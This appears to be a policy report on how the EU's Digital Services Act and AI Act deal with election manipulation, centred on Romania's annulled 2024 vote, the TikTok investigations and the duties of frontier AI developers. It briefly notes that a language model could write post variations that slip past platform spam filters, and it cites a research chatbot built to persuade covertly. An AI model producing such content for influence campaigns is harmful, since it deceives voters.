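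TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had tried to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR by mass-posting comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The number is close to the intelligence service's 25,000, but TikTok dated this network to December, after the first round, so it is unclear how far the two overlap.

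The evidence on money is firmer. Georgescu declared a campaign budget of zero. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that one user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in the month to 24 November to accounts that promoted Georgescu. A South African agency had offered influencers €1,000 to share a video, and some influencers did not mark their posts as paid. Prosecutors have since charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to the investigative outlet VSquare.

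Peșchir paid through his TikTok account, so TikTok had a record of the payments, which a platform would not have if its influencers took money privately. TikTok confirmed the sum four days after the vote, but it had apparently not asked beforehand why one user was giving so much to accounts that backed the same candidate.

### Generative AI played little visible part

The court found that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence", according to a translation quoted in OSW's *Romania* (2024). Dobrescu's summary of the ruling, in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025), gives no example of an AI-made video or an AI-run account. The intelligence service's detailed note on the TikTok campaign does not mention generated content either. The court may have meant recommendation algorithms.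 The Commission's announcement of its case does not mention generative AI.

The Romanian case is therefore mainly evidence about coordinated amplification, but it also shows which part of the work AI could take over. Albert cites an investigation by DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence operations, which found that the Telegram organisers told thousands of volunteers to personalise the material before posting it so that TikTok's filters would not treat it as spam. A language model can write thousands of such variations, so organisers using one would need far fewer volunteers.

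### Who was behind the campaign

The published documents fall short of establishing that Russia directed the campaign, though several accounts of the election treat this as fact. The Romanian Intelligence Service's note mentions Russia only in connection with a separate network that TikTok had linked to the Russian outlet Sputnik and that targeted users in Romania and Moldova. Another declassified document suggested that a "state actor" might have coordinated the accounts. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* reports that the agency also thought a highly skilled digital marketing firm was probably involved. The article cites Politico's reading that the documents strongly suggest, but do not directly state, that Russia tried to swing the vote.

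A more sceptical opinion piece, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), argues that the documents contain no sign of foreign funding. It points out that the paid influencers used three hashtags that did not name Georgescu, and that a Telegram group of 1,088 people is normal in a political campaign. It also calls it absurd that 797 accounts were older than TikTok. This last point is weak because TikTok took over the accounts of an earlier app, Musical.ly, in 2018.

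In a presentation on the election, EDMO (2025) traced some of the money behind the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a mainstream rival of Georgescu, and described the spending as a misuse of taxpayers' money. This fits the sceptics' point about the neutral hashtags, since influencers could have taken part without knowing whom they were helping.

None of this rules out Russian involvement, since intelligence services rarely publish their best evidence. But the DSA case does not depend on Russian involvement, because TikTok has the same duty to deal with manipulation of its service whether the operator is in Moscow or Bucharest.

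### Was the annulment worse than the campaign?

The court had confirmed the result on 2 December but reversed itself on its own initiative four days later. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". On this view, an annulment discards everyone's vote, including the votes of people who never opened TikTok, even though a hidden campaign may influence only some voters.

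The Venice Commission declined to judge the Romanian facts but said that courts should annul an election only if irregularities raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. Courts do not need proof that the result changed, because that would be too high a hurdle. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain what evidence it used and why the irregularities may have affected the outcome. Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian Elections* (2025) reports that the Commission's lawyers also said such a decision should not rest solely on classified information.

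The Romanian ruling meets some parts of this test better than others. The Venice Commission distinguishes between what candidates say, which freedom of expression largely protects, and breaches of the rules on campaign money and transparency, which can justify annulment in extreme cases. The zero budget and TikTok's confirmation of the payments concern such breaches and are the strongest part of the Romanian case. The evidence of an effect on votes is much weaker and rests largely on timing. Georgescu rose from under 1% to 10.6% in the polls during the campaign's most active weeks. But the last of those polls, from 20 and 21 November, showed less than half of Georgescu's actual vote share, so the pollsters may have been missing Georgescu's supporters all along.

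Some evidence supports the view that the annulment did more harm than the campaign. An opinion article, commonspace.eu's *Europe's Super Sunday*, reports that mistrust of the political system grew after the annulment. Sandbu (2026), in *The "Romanian Scenario" as a Security Risk*, traces how the case became a story of stolen democracy that people applied to other elections across Europe. Nobody has measured the harm the campaign did, because nobody knows how many votes it moved. Letting such a result stand also encourages future campaigns to risk using undeclared money.

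This dispute matters for the DSA because the court had to rely on intelligence notes. An independent finding about how TikTok's recommender system had treated Georgescu's videos would have given it better evidence, whatever the result. The campaign group Global Witness tried to produce such a finding with test accounts, and found that the feed strongly favoured Georgescu over the run-off opponent, Elena Lasconi. As Albert notes, the experiment could not show whether manipulation or ordinary users' interest caused the difference. The Commission can demand TikTok's internal logs, which might show the cause.

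### What the risk assessment and the audit could have warned of

TikTok's first risk assessment, from 2023, became public in the month of the vote. It left coordinated accounts out of its definition of the election risk, and EFF found that it contained no data on how well TikTok enforced its ban on political advertising and no benchmark for deciding that a risk was under control.

KPMG's audit of TikTok was due around the end of August 2024, before the network went into full operation on 11 November, but it could have found the weaknesses that the network used. KPMG could have checked whether TikTok reviewed large gifts to accounts that posted about candidates. The intelligence service also reported that TikTok had classified Georgescu's campaign posts as entertainment and therefore shown them without the usual limits on political content. KPMG could have tested for this kind of misclassification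 by drawing 100 Romanian-language political videos and counting how many TikTok had filed under another subject. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at most 10 points, which is enough to expose a widespread mistake.

KPMG declined to judge whether TikTok had met its risk duties because the Commission was already investigating the company on other subjects. TikTok's next audit, for the year that included the annulled vote, was not due for publication until late 2025, months after Romanians elected a president in the rerun.

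The Commission had less excuse for being surprised, because it could read TikTok's assessments before they were published. By December 2024 it had analysed those from 2023 and 2024. It could have asked in the autumn of 2023 why the company's definition left out coordinated accounts. It did send TikTok questions about manipulation and elections shortly before the Romanian vote, as 21 Romanian organisations noted in an open letter of 26 November 2024, published by the digital rights group ApTI. The letter criticised TikTok, the Commission and the Romanian regulator ANCOM for not engaging early or openly enough.

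### Two gears, and a case still open

Albert distinguishes two ways regulators apply the DSA. They either analyse systemic risks and gradually set standards, or respond hastily to a crisis under political pressure. Regulators were in crisis mode in the weeks after the Romanian vote, then took the slower approach in the case that followed.

Regulators can demand data from platforms within days, but they need a standard to judge it by, and only the slower work of reaching formal decisions produces one. Luise Quaritsch of the Jacques Delors Centre found that such a standard was missing when she reviewed the Romanian, German and Polish elections for the DSA Observatory. Platforms said their measures were effective, while outsiders kept finding failures. The available data was too incomplete, and the Commission's guidelines too vague, to show whether those failures broke the law. Quaritsch expects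 a formal decision to set the standard, but the Commission had not published one on elections at the time of the review.

The DSA sets no deadline for such a decision. In January 2026, more than a year into the case, the Commission told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting "facts and data from all parties involved", according to Romania Insider. One of them, Dan Barna, replied that Europe needed rapid response mechanisms instead of findings after the fact.

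On 8 October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier updated Romanian journalists on the investigation, which was still open, according to *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) by Agerpres, Romania's state news agency. He said the Commission was now also using other European elections as evidence of how TikTok behaves, and that the company faced a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The wider evidence may strengthen the case, but each new election also gives the Commission more to analyse before it can finish. A month later the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok, but these concerned the "rabbit hole" effect of its feed, as Sîrbu's *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”* (2026) reports.

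Regnier also insisted that the Commission does not care who wins elections, but added that it would of course prefer a "European" party. That remark, and the choice of TikTok as the target, make it harder to answer people who see the case as political. Albert argues that the Romanian evidence pointed to failures well beyond TikTok, and cites an investigation by the research group CheckFirst that found similar coordinated campaigns on Meta's platforms. Telegram, where the volunteers got their instructions, had no risk duties because the Commission had not designated it.

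TikTok changed some of its practices without waiting for a decision. It announced a team of 120 experts for the Romanian elections, and the Commission says the company took steps to better detect and label political accounts. Because the Commission has not issued a decision, outsiders cannot tell whether these steps would satisfy the law.

### Meetings, exercises and alerts

Regulators prepared more visibly for the German federal election of 23 February 2025, held two months after the Commission opened the TikTok case. Alvarado Rincón's *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy* describes their preparations. On 24 January the German regulator met with Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat, TikTok and X, along with national authorities and civil society groups. A week later it ran a stress test with the Commission and the same platforms, using invented incidents that included deepfakes, coordinated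 accounts, incitement to violence, and harassment meant to silence people.

Elon Musk was promoting the far-right AfD on X, and critics suspected the platform of changing its algorithm in the party's favour. On 17 January the Commission used its open case against X to demand internal documents on the recommender system and any recent changes to it. It also told X to keep documents on later changes until the end of 2025, and asked for technical access to check moderation and how accounts go viral. The Commission acted quickly, five weeks before the vote, but German voters did not learn from this whether the suspicion was justified.

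The German result matched the polls, so the election was not a hard test of these tools. Alvarado Rincón cites a Euractiv report that the platforms passed the exercise. Quaritsch nonetheless lists reports of missing election labels on relevant profiles and of false claims and hate speech in Facebook advertisements during the campaign. The exercise covered deepfakes and coordinated accounts, while the reported problems were mostly routine failures to apply existing rules. A regulator with a list of candidates could look for such failures by browsing the platforms for an afternoon.

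Fact-checkers and civil society groups could also use the alert system in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The Commission wants the system to cover every national election, in all relevant languages, with quick reviews and detailed feedback. But many groups send alerts unpaid, and Alvarado Rincón found that platforms dropped 31% of their commitments when the code came under the DSA. They cut commitments to support fact-checkers the most, by 64%, although fact-checkers are best placed to send alerts.

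Romania repeated its election in May 2025, after ANCOM held a round table and a stress test in March. Nicușor Dan, a pro-European independent, won, though the Atlantic Council says the country only narrowly avoided a far-right president. The result cannot simply be credited to the preparations, because the Romanian authorities had barred Georgescu from running. Global Witness tested TikTok again before the vote and reported that the feed still pushed much more far-right content than other political content. A member of the European Parliament cited that test in the Parliament's *Inquiry on DSA enforcement* (2025). As Quaritsch points out, the DSA does not require platforms to give candidates equal reach, so even a clear imbalance is not in itself a breach.

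The results of alerts are the easiest to count. In the German, Romanian and Polish elections of 2025, Democracy Reporting International flagged 482 suspicious TikTok accounts, and TikTok removed 394 of them, or 82%. The Romanian volunteers of 2024 would have been much harder to report, since most were real people who were allowed to support Georgescu.

Exercises may be most useful for routine procedural problems. On 20 November 2024, four days before the first round, Romania's electoral bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign material that lacked a legally required code. TikTok received the request at eight the next morning and confirmed almost 30 hours later that it had blocked the posts in Romania. Later checks found campaign content still visible to Romanians on election day. The 21 organisations thought the authorities' attempts to restrict posts were haphazard and ignored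 the DSA. A rehearsal in October could have settled which orders TikTok would accept, how quickly it had to act, and who would check that it had.

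## How the Commission enforces the risk duties

The Commission's election case against TikTok has been open for almost two years without preliminary findings. The Commission has got further in cases that are not about elections. It has fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for breaching the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, and has issued preliminary findings on the same duties against TikTok and Meta. Those cases are the best evidence so far of what the Commission expects from a risk assessment.

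### From the first request to the fine

A case usually moves from a request for information to formal proceedings and then, if the evidence supports the suspected breach, to preliminary findings. The company may then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. Unless the Commission accepts commitments from the company, the case can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

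The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the steps that follow a fine. Temu had three months to submit an action plan. The Board then has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide on the plan and set a deadline for carrying it out. A company that still does not comply may have to make periodic penalty payments. The Press Council of South Africa's *Understanding the EU’s Digital Services Act enforcement against X* adds that, as a last resort, a service could face a suspension of up to four weeks, which the authorities can extend.

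The dates below come from the Commission's announcements and, for Meta, partly from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The months in brackets are counted from the opening of proceedings.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 (9) | Fined 28 May 2026 (19) |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 (15) | Fined 20 July 2026 (28) |
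| Meta, tools for reporting illegal content | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 (18) | Commitments 30 November 2026 (31) |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 (24) | Open |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 (33) | Open |
| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | 3 December 2026 (31) | Open |
| TikTok, elections | 17 December 2024 | None | Open |

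The Commission sent its first requests for information to Temu and AliExpress about four months before it opened proceedings against them, and to Meta about six months before.

Suppose the Commission had opened a case against Plaza, the invented video app, in December 2025, two months after the fake clip appeared. At the pace of the AliExpress case, it would fine Plaza in April 2028 and decide on the action plan around September 2028, almost three years after the vote.

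Commitments can bring changes before a final decision, but they leave open what the law requires. In June 2025, AliExpress made commitments on its detection systems, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, among other things. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission found these commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. A year after they were made, the Commission still fined AliExpress over the risk duties. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's latest commitments, which give the company four months to improve its tools for reporting posts and contesting moderation decisions.

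### Chargers, toys and counterfeit clothes

The Commission fined Temu only for its risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about Temu's own marketplace. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu's assessment had therefore seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. It had also failed to examine properly how Temu's recommender system and paid influencers could spread them.

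The Commission dealt with Temu's safeguards separately. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, from 17 November 2026, calls the product checks and seller penalties ineffective and the moderation weak. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu required test reports for very few products and often did not check the ones it received. It also reports that Temu had classified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them in physical checks.

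The European Commission fined AliExpress for failures on both duties, according to its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). In its risk assessment, AliExpress overrated its detection system and ignored the mismatch between the number of moderators and their workload. It relied on a single figure that did not show whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or returning in a similar form. In its own tests, the Commission found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them.

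As for mitigation, AliExpress left some illegal products online for weeks after detecting them and did not properly apply its penalties to sellers. Some sellers avoided checks by listing products in the wrong category. The Romanian Intelligence Service described a similar weakness at TikTok, which had classified Georgescu's campaign posts as entertainment.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and told Jahangir that the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework". The Commission had reduced the fine because the DSA is new, so later offenders could pay more.

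### TikTok's feed and Meta's advertisements

The TikTok and Meta cases are closer to the problems of elections, but their findings are preliminary and the companies can still contest them.

In February 2026, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) states that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission also considered safeguards such as TikTok's screen-time tools and parental controls insufficient, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

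The November findings concern "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers both risk assessment and mitigation. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own reports, but investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly. The investigators also found that TikTok's tool for varying the feed did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button lost its effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see rather than on how long they watch.

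*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the findings with TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok had rated "online engagement risks" as one broad category, with medium-high inherent risk and medium residual risk. It justified the lower residual rating partly by the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the tool for varying the feed deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals cannot show whether the tool works.

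Meta's case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission says that users in the EU saw millions of these advertisements billions of times. Meta had not properly assessed how severe or likely the harm was, or analysed tactics that scammers used repeatedly. One such tactic is an AI-made or manipulated video in which a public figure claims to have profited from an investment.

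Meta also lacked adequate reporting tools and adequate measures to detect fake accounts created to post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. The Commission noted that Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual assessments.

### What the Commission expects

The Commission has not set out a general standard, but its objections overlap a great deal. It expects a company to use evidence about its own service, including tests, and to examine whether its recommender and advertising systems make the harm worse. Any figure a company uses to show that a safeguard works must measure what the safeguard is supposed to change. If a risk persists from one assessment to the next, the company should change its response.

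Several election assessments would do badly by this standard. X based its rating of the probability of election harm partly on the small share of its moderation work that concerned elections, but that share depends on how much X detects. TikTok's count of 75.7 million AI labels has the same weakness as AliExpress's single figure, because it does not show how many AI videos went unlabelled.

But the standard is easier to apply to marketplaces than to election risks, because there is no agreed test for whether a feed has harmed an election, as there is for whether a charger is safe. The Commission may also have to defend its reasoning in court if AliExpress challenges the fine.

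### If the impersonated person were a candidate

The Meta findings would apply directly to a scam that used a candidate's face to sell an investment, since a candidate is a public figure. They are harder to apply to a fake in which the candidate confesses to buying votes. The table applies the Commission's demands on Meta to that second case.

| What the Commission wants for scams | Equivalent for a faked candidate | Difficulty |
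|---|---|---|
| Assess scammers' known tactics | Assess cloned voices, false confessions and fakes released just before a vote | Each country votes rarely, so there is little past data |
| Verify advertisers | Verify whoever pays to promote a political post | Most fakes are unpaid posts, and identity checks on all users would threaten anonymous political speech |
| Detect fake accounts created in bulk | Do the same before elections | Real volunteers can behave like a network |
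| Let users report many advertisements easily | Give campaigns and fact-checkers a fast way to report fakes | Opponents can flood the system with false reports |
| Exchange warnings with banks | Exchange warnings with electoral authorities and fact-checkers | Authorities may have an interest in the result |
| Train reviewers and give them enough resources | Have reviewers who know the country on duty in the final days | Small countries need them too |

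The demand to assess specific tactics is the easiest to apply to generative AI. Fakes of candidates have appeared in several countries, so a company could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. A general rating for "election misinformation" would probably be too vague. The demand to detect fake accounts also applies well, because detection does not depend on what the accounts post.

Of the measures used against scams, removal transfers least well to election fakes, because scams are illegal while a fake of a candidate may be lawful satire. A platform could label such a fake or recommend it less, and the TikTok case suggests that the Commission will apply the risk duties to lawful content too.

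Enforcement is also harder when the harm happens quickly. The Commission could study scams on Meta's platforms over four yearly assessments because they kept appearing. The Plaza clip did its damage in three days, and a company could describe it as an isolated failure. The Commission would need to show that the platform was slow to act on similar fakes in several elections. This may be one reason the Commission is using other European votes as evidence in the TikTok election case.

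### Did any case rely on an audit?

The Commission does not mention an audit report as evidence in any of its announcements in these cases. For Temu, it cites the company's risk assessments and replies to questions, information from third parties, the product tests, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. For AliExpress, it lists similar sources, including its own investigations. For Meta, it mentions internal documents, complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators passed on, and public evidence from outside the company.

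These lists are short and may be incomplete, and the public evidence on Meta could include a published audit. But an audit could not have helped much with the main question. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined in 2024 to judge the risk duties, so the Commission had to build its cases without their judgment.

The Commission used something like an audit at Temu, but the testers worked for the Commission, not for the company. It could do the same for elections by paying a laboratory to upload harmless AI-made videos to each platform and measure how long the platform takes to label them, much as Indicator's reporters did. Jahangir reports that complaints from BEUC, a European consumer organisation, also contributed to the Temu case.

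The TikTok investigation also makes it harder to excuse the auditors' refusal to give an opinion on algorithmic systems. Commission officials told journalists that they obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and studied about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They said they had enough evidence without seeing the exact algorithm. The preparation took two and a half years, which a yearly audit could not match, but an auditor could test one feature on a smaller scale.

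### What became of the election investigations

When the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, it questioned whether Community Notes was effective against information manipulation and whether X's policies reduced risks to elections and civic discourse, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The €120 million fine two years later concerned other parts of the case. BABL AI's *EU Announces Formal Proceedings Against Social Media Giant, X, for Potential Violations* notes that the inquiry into information manipulation continued after the fine.

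The Commission's April 2024 case against Meta also began with concerns about elections. According to the news site EUbusiness, the Commission had suspicions about deceptive advertisements, disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which it described as possible risks to elections. It also questioned Meta's policy of showing users less political content and the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor civic debate in real time before the European Parliament election.

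Part of the suspicion about deceptive advertisements has led to the scam findings, which concern financial losses. The October 2025 findings on researchers' access to public data relate to the same problem as the missing monitoring tool. The Commission has not announced findings on disinformation campaigns or the demotion of political content. As of early December 2026, it had not announced even a preliminary finding on election risks against X, Meta or TikTok.

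### The free-expression objection

The US government has accused the EU of censorship over its enforcement of the DSA, and PPC Land mentions threats of tariffs. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to the EU's General Court to support X's attempt to annul its fine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and that the case was solid.

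X's fine is a weak example of censorship because none of its grounds concerned what users may post. The censorship objection is stronger against the risk duties. A company that could be fined 6% of its turnover over harm to "civic discourse" has a reason to suppress lawful posts, and it could do so without an order that users could challenge. The Commission is also a political body, as Regnier's remark about preferring a "European" party showed.

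The Commission's defenders have several answers. Joris van Hoboken, a legal scholar quoted by the Press Council of South Africa, says the DSA gives X plenty of legal ways to fight for its users' freedom of expression. He also warns that dropping the case would call into question the Commission's ability to enforce the law. Defenders can also point to the Meta case, in which the Commission suspected Meta of reducing the visibility of political content without meeting its duties. In the TikTok case, officials said they wanted no content removed and had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

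The TikTok case is a less reassuring model for elections because it required officials to decide that videos about sadness or body image are harmful when a feed repeats them. A similar election case would require them to decide which political themes are harmful when repeated, and a government should not make that choice. A case about fake accounts or undisclosed payments would avoid this problem.

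### The opposite complaint

Other critics say that the Commission does too little. In January, Eunews (2025) wrote that the EU's legal services were finding it increasingly difficult to conclude proceedings against X, Meta and TikTok, citing Georgescu's visibility on TikTok as an example. The Berlin-based Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November findings as the fifth in the TikTok case, which began in February 2024 and has no final decision. It estimates that a fine could reach about €10 billion, but argues that the company has little to fear until a decision comes.

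Some of the delay protects the accused company, which needs time to study the evidence and reply. The fine came 13 months after the findings in the AliExpress case and 10 months after in the Temu case. At that pace, a decision on Meta's scam advertisements would come between October 2027 and January 2028.

The lack of election findings is harder to explain by procedure alone. Jahangir sees enforcement moving from social media towards marketplaces, where unsafe products provide clear evidence. A decision about an election would also lead to accusations that the Commission was choosing the winner. US pressure may play a part, since the Commission has fined only Chinese marketplaces under the risk duties, while X's fine was about transparency. But the election case against Chinese-owned TikTok is unfinished too, and the Commission has just issued new findings against Meta, so US pressure is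 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The DSA does allow faster action. During an investigation, the Commission can order interim measures if users are at risk of serious harm, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie criticises it for not using them against TikTok. Before a vote, the Commission could order a platform to stop recommending posts from accounts if it had strong evidence that they were fake. It would need that evidence within days. A mistaken order could silence real supporters in the last week of a campaign, and a court ruling would come too late to help them.

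## What frontier AI rules require

The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024, a second law that makes companies assess systemic risk. It applies to developers of AI models, whether or not they run a service with millions of users. California and New York have passed narrower laws for the largest developers, the US government sees some models before release, and a few companies let outsiders review their safety claims. None of these arrangements includes a yearly compliance audit like the DSA's.

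### Which models the AI Act covers

Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model, and it must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

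The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below that number to the list, for example because many businesses use it.

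The DSA applies its systemic-risk rules based on a platform's number of users, while the AI Act relies mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, prefer the DSA's approach because a computing threshold can miss small systems that are deeply embedded in important infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anyone relies on. They also see no clear reason why mass manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

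In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra computing power added little to a model's persuasiveness, so a model trained with a tenth of the AI Act's computing threshold would probably be only slightly less persuasive than one that just reaches it. The Act's method has the advantage of working before launch, when a new model has no users to count.

### What their developers must do

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including tests that try to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market that day have until August 2027 to comply.

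The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the steps for systemic risk.

A signatory to the Code first writes a framework setting out how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It then applies the framework to each model and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, by the time it releases the model. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The first report is therefore tied to a model's release, whereas platforms mostly carry out their DSA assessments on a regular schedule.

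Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". The Code describes the last as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It also mentions long conversations, influence that people cannot detect, and damage to democratic processes. The hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues built into their chatbot would fit this description well, although it barely changed people's opinions.

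Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal for manipulation, because a convincing test needs thousands of paid participants and few organisations run such tests. The company chooses the evaluators, as it chooses its auditor under the DSA. Unlike the auditor, they test what the model can do, and nobody from outside has to check whether the company followed its own framework.

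The public sees much less than under the DSA. The full reports go to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Which election harms count

Harmful manipulation covers a frontier model that changes voters' minds through argument. It may also cover one that runs a network of fake accounts, if the model makes such networks much more capable.

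Wrong answers about how to vote are harder to fit into the rules on systemic risk. A chatbot that tells voters about a postal ballot that doesn't exist is not manipulating anyone, and weak models make this mistake at least as often as strong ones, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues list large-scale false answers among the systemic risks that both EU laws overlook. Cloned voices usually fall outside these rules too, because voice generators need far less computing power than the threshold. The developer must still mark the output but does not have to assess how it could affect an election.

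The AI Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, which brings duties on risk management and human oversight. A campaign's persuasion bot would qualify, but a general chatbot normally would not, because its developer built it for other purposes. Software that only helps a campaign with logistics is exempt. The amendment adopted this summer postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so they will not yet apply when France elects its next president.

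Incident reports would also arrive late for a clip like the one on Plaza, the invented video app. The Code gives developers 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. An election fake would count as a serious incident only if it breached rules that protect fundamental rights, and the developer would then have 15 days. If the voice tool's developer had signed the Code and learned of the clip on 2 October, it could wait until 17 October to report it, twelve days after the vote.

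### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, nobody could enforce developers' duties. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can also demand documents and access to a model in order to evaluate it (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

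Access to the model is the most promising of these powers for elections. The Commission's own tests gave it strong evidence against Temu and AliExpress, and it could test a chatbot's persuasiveness in a similar way, without waiting for the company's figures. But it may not have enough staff. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

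### ChatGPT and Grok under both laws

From January 2027, OpenAI will have duties under the DSA for ChatGPT's search function and under the AI Act for the model behind it. The AI Act covers whether the model could manipulate people at scale, while the DSA covers how the service affects elections in the EU. OpenAI could test the model's ability to manipulate people in an experiment on volunteers before release. To assess the service's effect on elections, it would need to know how many French voters discuss the election with ChatGPT, and in which languages it gives wrong answers.

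This difference helps with conversations that involve no web search, which the DSA may not cover. The AI Act presumes that the DSA covers models inside very large services, unless a significant risk falls outside the DSA. If ordinary chat is not a "related system", persuasion in ordinary chat would seem to be such a risk. OpenAI would then have to assess it under the AI Act and could not rely on its DSA assessment. The public would probably see only a summary of the result, if that.

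Grok shows the reverse problem, that testing a model alone can miss risks that come from building it into a platform. Hacker and colleagues treat these risks as a separate category, and their main example is Grok's sexual images on X. An evaluator who tested Grok without X's guidelines would also probably have missed most of the slant in its explanations of posts about abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU legislation may not be enough to deal with AI that shapes opinion in this way.

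X and xAI at least have the same owner. If Plaza rented a model from a separate developer and added its own instructions, the developer would normally test the model without them. Plaza would be the only company in a position to find the slant, and only the DSA would require it to check.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24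 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

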